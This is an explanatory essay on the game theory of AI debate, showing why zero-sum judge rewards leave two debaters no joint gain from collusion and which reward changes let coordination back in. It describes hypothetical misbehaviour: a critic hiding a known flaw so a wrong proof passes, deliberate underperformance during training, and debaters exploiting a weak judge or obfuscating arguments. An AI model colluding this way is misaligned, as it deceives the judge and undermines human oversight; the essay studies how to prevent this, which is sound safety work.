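# Collusion between AI debaters: what zero-sum rewards exclude and which reward changes let it back in

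## Debate as a two-player game and the kinds of equilibrium

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner, and each model earns reward for winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to get honest answers from models more capable than the person judging them. One worry is that two capable debaters might earn more reward by working together against the judge than by exposing each other. Whether they can depends on how their rewards add up.

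In the basic version of debate, two models see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which model said the most true and useful things. One model wins exactly when the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports and learned about them only because Alice stood to gain by bringing them up.

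Irving and colleagues planned to train debaters by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and improves from the results, as AlphaZero did at Go and chess. They claimed that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but left this to be tested by experiment. If the claim is true, they expected that at equilibrium both models would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, each looking for whatever the other had missed.

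Later work often uses an asymmetric form of the game, in which one model, the proposer, gives an answer and another, the critic, attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, train a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They sample the judge's verdict eight times. The proposer receives the fraction of votes in its favour, r, and the critic receives 1 − r, so a proposer that wins six of the eight votes gets 0.75 and its critic gets 0.25. This part of the reward, the judge reward, always adds up to 1 across the two players.

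The judge's rewards to the two debaters sum to a constant, but the total can change when a designer adds penalties. Kenton and colleagues, for example, also deduct reward for critiques over a word limit and for badly formatted output.

### What collusion would look like

Suppose the proposer hands in a proof that divides by zero in line 12. The critic has spotted this, and writes that it finds no material flaw. The judge, who would never have found line 12 unaided, passes the proof. This is about the plainest case of collusion there is: a critic leaves a known flaw unmentioned, and a wrong answer goes through. (A critic that simply missed the flaw is weak, not colluding. From the transcript alone the two look the same.)

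The models can collude without exchanging messages or forming a plan. If training rewards the pair more for staying silent than for criticizing each other, they can learn to stay silent.

Irving and colleagues saw the danger in changing the payoffs. They considered rewarding both agents whenever both act honestly, which makes the game nonzero-sum. But nobody has a prior definition of honesty to give the judge, so the two agents "could collude and make statements that sound consistent but are both lies." Irving and colleagues also imagined a debater hacking the debate's software so that both sides win forever, in which case the total reward is again no longer fixed.

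With the judge reward alone, the critic loses reward by staying silent about a flaw. Suppose the judge gives the flawed proof r = 0.9 if nobody objects and r = 0.2 if the critic points to line 12 (the figures are invented). The critic gets 0.1 if it stays silent and 0.8 if it objects. The 0.7 it gives up goes to the proposer, which cannot return any of it without losing the same amount. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the models cannot both gain by colluding.

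The debaters could still try to trade favours across debates, with the critic staying silent in one in return for an easy win in a later one. Irving and colleagues argue that remembering past debates does not change optimal play when each debate is zero-sum, because a strategy that treats every debate separately does at least as well. Extending this intuition to every kind of coordinated play requires some definitions.

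### Strategies, payoffs and the value of a game

A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player does in every possible situation. A critic's strategy is a rule that turns any question and answer into a critique, so "read the proof and report the first false line" is one strategy, even though it produces different words in different debates. Debaters write texts of limited length in a finite alphabet, so each has a finite, though very large, number of strategies. Below, *a* denotes a strategy of the proposer and *b* a strategy of the critic.

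A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over strategies. A language model with fixed weights picks its words partly at random, so it plays a mixed strategy.

A player's *payoff* from a pair of strategies is its average reward when the players use those strategies. Let r(a, b) be the proposer's judge reward when the proposer uses strategy a and the critic uses strategy b, averaged over the training questions and any randomness in the judge. The critic's payoff is then 1 − r(a, b). A game is *constant-sum* if the payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome, and *zero-sum* if that number is 0. Subtracting ½ from each player's payoff makes this game zero-sum without changing how any player's own strategies compare with each other. Kenton and colleagues also note that their constant-sum reward has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one.

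A small invented game shows what a player can guarantee itself. The game concerns a proof with two steps. The proposer has room to defend only one step in detail, and the critic has room to attack only one. They write at the same time, a variant that Irving and colleagues also consider. The table gives the proposer's judge reward.

| | Critic attacks step 1 | Critic attacks step 2 |
|---|---|---|
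| Proposer defends step 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Proposer defends step 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A proposer that always defends step 1 can count on only 0.3, because a critic that expects this will attack step 2. Always defending step 2 secures 0.5. Mixing does better. If the proposer defends step 1 a quarter of the time, it earns

¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0.6 when the critic attacks step 1, and

¼ × 0.3 + ¾ × 0.7 = 0.6 when the critic attacks step 2.

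So it gets 0.6 whatever the critic does. If the critic attacks each step half the time, defending step 1 yields (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and defending step 2 yields (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, so it cannot guarantee itself more.

A *minimax strategy* secures the best payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. (Some texts say "maxmin" when the player is maximizing reward.) Here the proposer's minimax strategy is the ¼–¾ mix, and the critic's is the even mix. The *value* of a zero-sum or constant-sum game is the payoff that minimax play guarantees to the first player. In this game the value is 0.6 for the proposer, which leaves 0.4 for the critic.

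It is no accident that the proposer's best guarantee and the critic's best cap meet at the same number. John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes this for every finite two-player zero-sum game. In symbols, with *x* and *y* for mixed strategies of the proposer and the critic,

max over x of min over y of r(x, y) = min over y of max over x of r(x, y).

### Three kinds of equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixed strategies, played independently, such that neither player can raise its payoff by changing its strategy alone. Farina (2024) proves in the MIT lecture notes *Setting and equilibria* that a pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are minimax strategies. Any minimax strategy of one player therefore forms an equilibrium with any minimax strategy of the other, so the players have nothing to coordinate on.

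Irving and colleagues stated their hope for debate in terms of Nash equilibria, and later theory has done the same. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the proposer to answer almost all questions correctly. Whether minimax play is honest is a separate question that depends on the judge.

The assumption that the debaters play independently is a problem, because two debaters trained together may well have correlated strategies. Collusion is coordinated behaviour, so an equilibrium concept that assumes independence would leave it out.

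Let μ be a joint distribution over pairs (*a*, *b*), with any correlation between the two. It is usually described as the work of a mediator, who draws a pair from μ and privately recommends *a* to the proposer and *b* to the critic. Both players know μ, but each sees only its own recommendation and is free to disobey it. Whether μ counts as an equilibrium depends on when a player must decide whether to obey.

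In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, or CCE, each player must choose before seeing its recommendation. It can commit to following whatever comes, or it can ignore the mediator and play one fixed strategy of its own. The distribution μ is a CCE if committing is at least as good for both players. Write E for the average over pairs (a, b) drawn from μ, and u and w for the payoffs of the proposer and the critic. The condition is

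E[ u(a, b) ] ≥ E[ u(a′, b) ] for every fixed strategy a′ of the proposer, and

E[ w(a, b) ] ≥ E[ w(a, b′) ] for every fixed strategy b′ of the critic.

With only the judge reward in play, u = r and w = 1 − r. The condition means that neither player gains on average by switching to a single strategy while the other carries on as before. Once the proposer has switched to a′, its own recommendation no longer matters, and neither does any correlation between the two players. The right-hand side of the first line therefore depends on the critic only through how often it plays each *b* overall. These frequencies are the critic's *marginal*, its distribution of play under μ, ignoring what the proposer does.

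A *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, lets a player look first. It sees its recommendation, works out what this implies about the other player, and may then deviate. The proposer can therefore use any rule φ that maps each recommended strategy to a replacement, and the condition becomes

E[ u(a, b) ] ≥ E[ u(φ(a), b) ] for every rule φ,

with the matching line for the critic. The CCE condition covers only the rules φ that give the same replacement every time. Since a correlated equilibrium has to survive more temptations, every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, but not the other way round. Nash equilibria sit inside both sets. As Farina puts it, a Nash equilibrium is a CCE that happens to be a product distribution, meaning that the players randomize independently.

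Rock-paper-scissors has a CCE that is not a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, as in a debate. Let μ recommend the same throw to both players, with rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time. If both follow it, every round is a draw and each earns ½. A player who ignores the mediator and always makes the same throw faces an opponent who throws each option a third of the time, and so also earns ½ on average. Neither player gains by ignoring the mediator, so μ is a CCE. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to throw rock knows that the opponent will throw rock too, and can earn 1 by throwing paper.

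It may seem that the CCE condition, which tests so few deviations, is too weak to say much about debate. But a fixed strategy is a whole plan, and a plan can react to what the other debater writes. Suppose that under μ the critic always follows one plan, and that plan includes keeping quiet about flaws like the one in line 12. The same plan with the silence taken out is also a single fixed strategy. If reporting flaws earns the critic more judge reward and costs it nothing elsewhere, this deviation pays and μ is not a CCE. In constant-sum games the condition turns out to be stronger still: however correlated μ is, each player's marginal must be a minimax strategy. (The rock-paper-scissors example fits, since throwing each option a third of the time is the minimax strategy there.)

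### Regret, and why training makes play correlated

This matters for training because ordinary repeated play can produce the correlation without a mediator. We can show this using regret.

Let the two debaters play T rounds. In round t the proposer uses the mixed strategy xₜ and the critic uses yₜ, which in training would be the two policies as they stand at update t. The proposer's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy throughout, against the same sequence of critics:

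Regret = max over a′ of Σₜ u(a′, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ).

The critic's regret is defined the same way, with the roles swapped. Average regret is regret divided by T. A player has low average regret if no single plan, used for the whole run, would have served it much better than what it did.

Now take the record of play. Pick one of the T rounds at random, then draw *a* from xₜ and *b* from yₜ. This gives a joint distribution; call it μ. Under μ the proposer's average payoff is

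E[ u(a, b) ] = (1/T) Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ),

and if it had switched to a fixed a′ it would have been

E[ u(a′, b) ] = (1/T) Σₜ u(a′, yₜ).

Subtracting the first from the second and taking the best a′ gives the proposer's average regret, which is the regret divided by T. So if neither debater's average regret exceeds ε, neither can gain more than ε by deviating from μ to a fixed strategy, which makes μ an approximate CCE with error ε. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives this argument and calls it folklore. Typical learning algorithms shrink the error in proportion to 1/√T, according to *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

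The derivation doesn't assume that the payoffs add up to a constant. It still holds if a designer adds a length penalty or a bonus to either reward, provided regret is measured in the new rewards. A constant sum allows the further step from a CCE to minimax play.

The correlation arises because both debaters' policies change over time and the record pools all the rounds. Within each round, the debaters draw their strategies independently, without coordinating. Suppose that in the first half of training the proposer writes bare answers and the critic complains about missing steps, while in the second half the proposer writes long derivations and the critic checks the algebra. In the pooled record, bare answers always appear with complaints about missing steps, and long derivations always appear with algebra checks, each pairing half the time. If the two debaters' strategies were independent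 in the pooled record, each of the four combinations would appear a quarter of the time.

If two rock-paper-scissors players cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step for 300 rounds, every round is a draw, and at half a point per draw each player earns 150. The best fixed throw would have won 100 rounds, drawn 100 and lost 100, also earning 150. Both players therefore have zero regret, and their record is exactly the CCE described earlier. But a player who had replaced each throw with the one that beats it would have earned 300. Game theorists call this 150-point shortfall *swap regret*, and the record is close to a correlated equilibrium only if both players have low swap regret. That is a lot to expect from a training run. Low ordinary regret is a more modest assumption, so CCE is the natural equilibrium notion for debate training, provided training does achieve low regret.

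*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies when debaters could achieve low regret efficiently. There are N = 2ⁿ possible responses of length n, and n may be in the hundreds or thousands, so an algorithm cannot examine them one by one. The paper instead assumes that a debater can call an oracle, a routine that returns a good response to the opponent's past play. An AI model would fill this role. An oracle that returns the exact best response is not enough for an efficient algorithm with low regret, but one that first adds random noise to the payoffs is, and regret over T rounds then grows only as √(T ln N). For n = 1,000, ln N is about 693, so average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for low *internal regret*, which is how much more a debater would have gained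 by replacing one particular action with another wherever it occurred. Low internal regret also leads to correlated equilibria. Co-author Elad Hazan's talk on the work, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, describes the improvement as going from 2^1000 to 1,000.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) starts from the fact that nearly all of those 2ⁿ strings are gibberish. If a small hidden set of strategies always earns more than the rest, the paper's algorithm has swap regret that depends on the size of that set and not on N, the total number of strategies. The algorithm also keeps ordinary regret low in every game.

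These guarantees apply to particular algorithms, and reinforcement learning on a large language model isn't one of them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise a different objection, that both analyses treat debate as a repeated game with one fixed payoff matrix, so the debaters never have to learn what the judge accepts. In their own model, the debaters must learn this from one verdict per question. The paper constructs cases where adversarial debaters cannot learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters can after a constant number of mistakes.

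Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge. They described a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to point out lies for lack of practice, and then lose for a while to an agent that has gone back to lying. Regret can measure such a period. Nobody can search through every fixed strategy to find the best one, but any single strategy gives a lower bound on regret. For example, one can run a critic saved early in training against every saved version of the proposer and compare its average reward with what the actual critics earned. If the old critic earns 0.2 more per debate, the critic's average regret was at least 0.2, and the record of that run is not close to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

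## Why correlated play in a zero-sum debate reduces to minimax strategies

If a training run leaves neither debater with any regret, the record of their play, μ, is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which may contain any amount of coordination. If the judge reward is also the only reward, a theorem implies that each debater's marginal is a minimax strategy and that the average judge reward equals the value of the game. Neither debater therefore earns more by coordinating than it could have secured on its own.

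### The proof

The first step is to work out what a debater faces once it stops coordinating. Let x be the proposer's marginal under μ and y the critic's, so that y(b) is the share of debates in which the critic uses plan b. If the proposer always plays a′ while the critic carries on as before, the proposer earns on average

Σ over a and b of μ(a, b) · r(a′, b).

Since r(a′, b) does not involve a, we can add up μ(a, b) over a first. That gives y(b), and the sum becomes

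Σ over b of y(b) · r(a′, b) = r(a′, y).

This is what a′ would earn against a critic that draws its plans from y independently. In the run where bare answers always met complaints about missing steps and long derivations always met algebra checks, a proposer that switches to long derivations throughout would meet each kind of critique half the time. MacQueen (2023) proves this step for every two-player game, zero-sum or not, in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

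The second step puts the two CCE conditions side by side. Let R be the average judge reward under μ. The proposer doesn't gain by switching, so

R ≥ r(a′, y) for every a′.

The critic earns 1 − R on average, and would earn 1 − r(x, b′) if it switched to b′. It doesn't gain either, so

1 − R ≥ 1 − r(x, b′) for every b′, which is the same as R ≤ r(x, b′) for every b′.

That last rearrangement is the only place where the proof needs a constant sum. It turns a condition on the critic's reward into a condition on the proposer's, which works because the first is always 1 minus the second. (Any other constant would do as well.) Chaining the two conditions gives

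r(a′, y) ≤ R ≤ r(x, b′) for every a′ and every b′.

The right half means that a proposer playing x earns at least R against any critic, and the left half means that no proposer earns more than R against y. So no strategy guarantees the proposer more than R, and since x guarantees R, x is a minimax strategy. No critic can hold the proposer below R, because the proposer can always play x. Since y holds the proposer to at most R, y is also a minimax strategy, and R is the value of the game.

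Because some algorithms drive both players' average regret to zero in any finite game, the proof also yields von Neumann's minimax theorem, which it doesn't rely on.

Conversely, if x and y are minimax strategies and the average reward equals the value, then both CCE conditions hold. So play in a CCE can be correlated as long as the correlation doesn't change the average reward, as in the rock-paper-scissors record where every round was a draw.

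Correlation that does move the average reward gives one player a reason to leave. In the earlier game about a two-step proof, the proposer's minimax strategy was to defend step 1 a quarter of the time, the critic's was to attack each step half the time, and the value was 0.6. Keep those frequencies, but let the critic attack step 1 whenever the proposer defends it. The proposer then defends step 1 against an attack on step 1 in a quarter of debates, defends step 2 against an attack on step 1 in another quarter, and defends step 2 against an attack on step 2 in the remaining half. It earns

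¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.7,

and the critic gets 0.3. If the critic ignored the arrangement and always attacked step 1, it would get 1 − (¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.5) = 0.4. The arrangement costs the critic 0.1 per debate, which is exactly its regret.

The marginals matter because a debater may face a new opponent after training. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that a new opponent has no access to the history that correlated the old players' choices, so a player can use only its marginal strategy against that opponent. The theorem means that a debate proposer's marginal strategy guarantees it at least the value of the game against any critic, including one it never trained with.

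### When some regret remains

Real training runs end with some regret. Write α for the proposer's average regret and β for the critic's. The two conditions loosen to

r(a′, y) ≤ R + α for every a′, and r(x, b′) ≥ R − β for every b′.

So x guarantees the proposer at least R − β, while y limits every proposer to at most R + α. The value lies between these two numbers, which are α + β apart.

If the debaters play x and y independently, averaging the second condition over the critic's plans gives r(x, y) ≥ R − β, so the proposer can gain at most (R + α) − (R − β) = α + β by switching. The same bound holds for the critic. If both regrets are at most ε, neither debater can gain more than 2ε, so the marginals of an ε-CCE form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, which is MacQueen's version of the result.

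Suppose a run of 10,000 debates gives the proposer an average judge reward of 0.61, with average regrets of 0.02 for the proposer and 0.03 for the critic (invented figures). Then:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| What the proposer's marginal earns against any critic | at least 0.61 − 0.03 = 0.58 |
| What any proposer earns against the critic's marginal | at most 0.61 + 0.02 = 0.63 |
| Value of the game | between 0.58 and 0.63 |
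| Gain from switching when both play their marginals | at most 0.05 |

The proposer's guarantee depends on the *critic's* regret. If the critic passed up good objections during training, the average of 0.61 overstates how well the proposer would do against a better critic.

In this setting, playing the marginal means picking one of the proposer's saved versions at random for each debate, and the guarantee applies to that mixture of versions.

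If both debaters use the algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse and their responses have length 1,000, the gap between the two guarantees falls to about 0.2 after 69,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. Cutting the gap to 0.05 takes sixteen times as many rounds, or about 1.1 million.

The sum of the two regrets has a meaning of its own. The proposer's average regret is the most that any a′ earns against y, minus R. The critic's is R minus the least that the proposer's marginal x earns against any b′. When we add them, R cancels:

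α + β = max over a′ of r(a′, y) − min over b′ of r(x, b′).

Game theorists call the right-hand side the duality gap. It can't be negative, because r(x, y) lies between the two terms. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to separate zero-sum games from other games. In a constant-sum debate, the debaters can't both beat their best fixed strategies.

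### A game where coordination pays

If the payoffs don't sum to a constant, both players can do better than their best fixed strategy. MacQueen and Wright give a two-by-two example. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays b | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Let μ pick the top-left cell half the time and the bottom-right cell half the time. Each player averages 0.5. If the row player always plays a, it gets 1 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0. If it always plays b, it averages −0.5. The column player's averages are the same with a and b swapped. Neither player gains by switching to a fixed action, so μ is a CCE.

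The marginals are half a and half b for each player. If the players draw from them independently, all four cells are equally likely, and each player averages (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25, down from 0.5 when they coordinated. The marginals are not an equilibrium, because the row player could get 0 by always playing a.

The proof fails at the only step that uses the constant-sum assumption. The payoffs add up to 1 in two of the cells and to −2 in the other two, so the column player's condition can't be turned into a statement about the row player. Each player's best fixed strategy earns 0 and its actual play earns 0.5, so both players have an average regret of −0.5, which is impossible in a constant-sum game.

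A stricter equilibrium concept wouldn't help. A row player who hears "play a" knows the column player will play a too, and gets 1 by obeying and −1 by disobeying. If it hears "play b", it gets 0 by obeying and −1 by disobeying. The column player has the same incentives, so μ is a full correlated equilibrium, in which neither player gains by deviating even after seeing its recommendation.

Learning algorithms can find such outcomes by themselves. Anagnostides and colleagues study optimistic mirror descent, a low-regret algorithm that uses a prediction of the next payoffs in each update. They prove that in two-player games without a constant sum, if play stays away from Nash equilibrium, both players' total regrets become negative and keep falling in proportion to time, so each player does strictly better than it could with any fixed strategy.

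The theorem still holds approximately when the sum of the payoffs is only nearly constant. MacQueen and Wright consider games in which every payoff lies within δ of the matching payoff in some constant-sum game. Moving from one game to the other shifts each side of a CCE condition by at most δ, so a CCE of the actual game is a 2δ-CCE of the constant-sum game. Its marginals then form a 4δ-Nash equilibrium of the constant-sum game, by the 2ε rule. If extra bonuses and penalties never change either debater's reward by more than 0.01, the marginals form a 0.04-Nash equilibrium of the game with the judge reward alone. This holds even for a bonus that the debaters can only earn together. For larger bonuses and penalties, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful, and the form they take starts to matter.

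### Where the result comes from

Game theorists have long known the theorem, and MacQueen calls it well known. The CCE condition goes back to Moulin and Vial (1978), who asked in *Strategically zero-sum games* which games leave the players nothing to gain by correlating their play. They found that strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which correlation can't improve on any Nash equilibrium where both players use every strategy with positive probability.

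Later work tied the result to learning. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a player who switches to other strategies with probabilities proportional to its regret for not having played them. In a two-person zero-sum game, this simple rule also yields the minimax value. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, list the fact about marginals among the standard properties of two-person zero-sum games, and draw the consequence for training: if the players use any no-regret algorithms, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. (Their own theorem extends this to certain networks of more than two players.)

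The payoff result has also been proved separately. *Geometry, Correlated Equilibria and Zero-Sum Games* (Viossat, 2003) defines a class of games that includes all two-player zero-sum games, and shows that in the two-player games of this class, every correlated equilibrium gives the same payoffs as some Nash equilibrium. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves directly that every correlated equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game gives v to one player and −v to the other. The chain of inequalities above proves the same for every CCE, a larger set than the correlated equilibria.

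### Debates with several turns

The proof covers debates of any length, since a strategy is a plan for the whole debate. But many learning algorithms improve play one turn at a time. Theorists study these algorithms using a *Markov game*. At each turn, the players see the current state and choose actions, which determine the rewards and the probability of each next state.

Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, prove the theorem for two-player zero-sum Markov games. A joint policy here gives a distribution over action pairs in each state, and a player's marginal policy gives the corresponding distribution over that player's own actions. If the joint policy is an ε-CCE, the marginal policies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, as before. The proof uses the same inequalities, but the first step must also account for the effect of a player's actions on the next state.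 A player who deviates chooses its actions independently of the recommendations, so its reward and the next state depend on the opponent only through the opponent's marginal policy in the current state.

The result covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, and Kalogiannis and Panageas leave other policies as an open problem. This restriction matters less in debate, because we can treat the whole transcript so far as the state. Even then, the result would not cover a pair of debaters that share a random signal at the start and use it over several turns, but the version with whole plans does.

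Whether a debater has regret depends on which deviations we consider. MacQueen and Wright give a small example in which a player makes two decisions and earns 1. Changing both decisions would earn it 2, but changing either one alone gains nothing. A critic could be in this position if it has to raise a flaw in its first turn and defend the objection in its second. Raising the flaw without the defence fails, and the defence is useless if the flaw never came up. The critic appears to have no regret if we test only one changed turn at a time, but it does have regret when measured against whole plans, as the CCE condition requires.

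Low regret can also be hard to reach. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, prove that learning the best response to a fixed opponent in a Markov game is as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem they take to be computationally intractable. This rules out an efficient general method in which each player separately runs a no-regret algorithm. Their own algorithm avoids this problem by controlling both players at once. In each state it computes a CCE from optimistic and pessimistic estimates of future reward, and the players draw their actions from it jointly. It then extracts a separate policy for each player, and these policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The number of games it needs grows with the product of the number of states and each player's number of actions, so it isn't practical when every transcript is a state. It still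 illustrates the theorem's logic, because the players coordinate during training but end up with policies that work when played independently.

### What this means for a silent critic

The critic that sees the division by zero in line 12 and keeps quiet earns 0.1, while an objection would have earned it 0.8. If a tenth of all proofs contain such a flaw and the critic stays silent on every one, a critic that reported these flaws but otherwise behaved the same would earn 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 more per debate. The silent critic therefore has an average regret of at least 0.07, so the run is not a CCE, whatever understanding the two debaters have reached.

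Even if the critic's average regret is only 0.03, it could still be staying silent on 0.03/0.07, or about 43%, of the flawed proofs. The rarer the flaws, the lower the average regret has to be to rule out frequent silence on them, so it makes sense to measure regret separately on questions where a wrong answer is likely.

On such questions, we can cap what collusion achieves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) writes debate as one game for each input, in which the first player's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts and the second player's is 1 minus that probability. Suppose that for some false claim the critic has a strategy that keeps acceptance to at most 0.2, whatever the proposer does. The critic's condition alone then gives

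R ≤ 0.2 + β,

where β is the critic's average regret on that claim. With β = 0.03, the verifier accepts the claim at most 23% of the time, even if the debaters have coordinated throughout. The proposer's regret doesn't enter into it. To get the false claim accepted more often, the critic has to give up reward that it could have had.

The theorem also covers deals in which the proposer returns the critic's favor in a later debate. Ten debates can be treated as one long game, in which each plan may react to what happened earlier. The rewards add up to 10 in every outcome, so the debaters have no joint surplus to share and the theorem applies. If the value of a single debate is v, the proposer can guarantee itself 10v by playing its minimax strategy each time, and the critic can hold it to 10v in the same way. Every CCE of the long game therefore gives the proposer 10v in total. A simple trade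 also fails, because the proposer does better by accepting the critic's silence in one debate and then playing to win the next.

All of this applies once the critic's regret is low, which training may fail to achieve. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that debate training can bound the share of a model's outputs that are misaligned, provided the model does not deliberately underperform during training. A critic that knows about line 12 and never mentions it is underperforming in this sense. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model tries and that earns reward. If the critic never tries the objection, it never receives the 0.8, and its regret can stay at 0.07 for the whole run.

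## What the theorem leaves open

Suppose that training meets the theorem's conditions, so that the judge reward is the only reward, the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, and neither debater has any regret. Each debater's marginal is then a minimax strategy, and the pair has no joint profit to share by colluding. But a developer who relies on debate also wants debates that a person can learn from and true answers from the model that goes into use, and the theorem does not guarantee either.

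### Debates that always end in a draw

The rock-paper-scissors players from earlier, who always make the same throw as each other, are in a CCE but not a correlated equilibrium. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, both earn 0, the value of the game. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) gives the same example for a whole population of players, who all receive one randomly chosen throw.

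If the players chose their throws independently, only a third of the rounds would be draws. The rewards don't show the difference. MacQueen proves that if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, the average reward under joint play is within ε of the average under independent play with the same marginals. Each player also makes every throw a third of the time, as it should, so the pattern shows up only when someone compares both players' throws round by round.

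In a debate, this could change which answers get through. Suppose a draw means the judge's votes split evenly, so that r = 0.5, and the developer approves every answer that gets at least half the votes. Under independent play, the proposer wins, draws and loses equally often, so two thirds of its answers pass. If every debate ends in a draw, all of its answers pass. The average judge reward is 0.5 in both cases. With only draws, a supervisor who reads the transcripts also learns less, because there are no decisive debates to show which answers fail under attack.

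The arrangement only works if neither debater can see the other's choice before making its own. If the critic reads the answer before replying, it can win every round with a single fixed plan, "look at the throw and beat it". Correlation can persist in choices that the debaters make simultaneously, or in details that don't affect the verdict. The theory also doesn't predict which pattern a run will end up with. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* shows that for a class of low-regret learners, average play approaches the set of CCEs but need not settle on any one of them.

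Correlation is impossible if both minimax strategies are unique and pure, meaning that each debater has one best plan and always follows it. Every debate then uses the same pair of plans, so there is no variation to correlate. This is unlikely in natural-language debates, because a debater can usually word the same objection in many ways that earn the same reward.

### Minimax play can be dishonest

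What a debater can guarantee itself depends on the judge it has. Suppose the judge can't follow objections about division by zero, and gives the flawed proof r = 0.7 whatever the critic writes. A proposer that admits it has no proof gets 0.4. Handing in the flawed proof is then minimax play, and no objection from the critic changes the outcome. Nobody colludes and the theorem holds, but the wrong answer wins. (Debaters do learn to exploit judges, as the experiments described later show.)

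Theorists have therefore looked for debate rules under which honesty wins. Even a reliable judge isn't enough to ensure this, because of *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. But they can't find out which without factoring the number, which is too hard for either of them. The critic has to guess an interval, and will probably guess wrong and lose.

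In prover-estimator debate, the critic doesn't have to do this search. The proposer, called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim directly. If one of ten intervals contains a factor, the estimator can give each interval a 90% probability of having none, and a prover that also doesn't know where the factor is has little to gain from disputing these estimates.

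*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can limit what a dishonest prover earns on average, even from obfuscated arguments. An honest prover can secure a positive reward against any estimator, provided that it knows the answers to its own subclaims and that its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors grow by at most a factor of ρ on the way to the conclusion: when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever the majority finds, ρ is 4. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects it.)

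The guarantee is for a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then gives its best response. In a zero-sum game, a leader who may randomize can do no better than commit to a minimax strategy, so this is close to a minimax equilibrium. In every such Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, but the conditions are strict. With ρ = 4 and arguments three levels deep, choosing ε = 0.01 guarantees 95% correct answers only if each of the two assumptions holds on all but about one question in 25,600, and neither player can gain more than about 0.00004 by deviating. A run with average regrets of 0.02 and 0.03 falls far short of this. The guarantee also concerns the average over questions, so the prover may still get away with a false answer to a particular one. The paper recommends updating the estimator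 several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, the proposer splits its claim into subclaims and answers all of them itself. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers, and wins at once if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the proposer claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug when a majority don't, it must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies it counts as supportive. A random pick among those studies therefore finds a misreported one with probability at least ¼.

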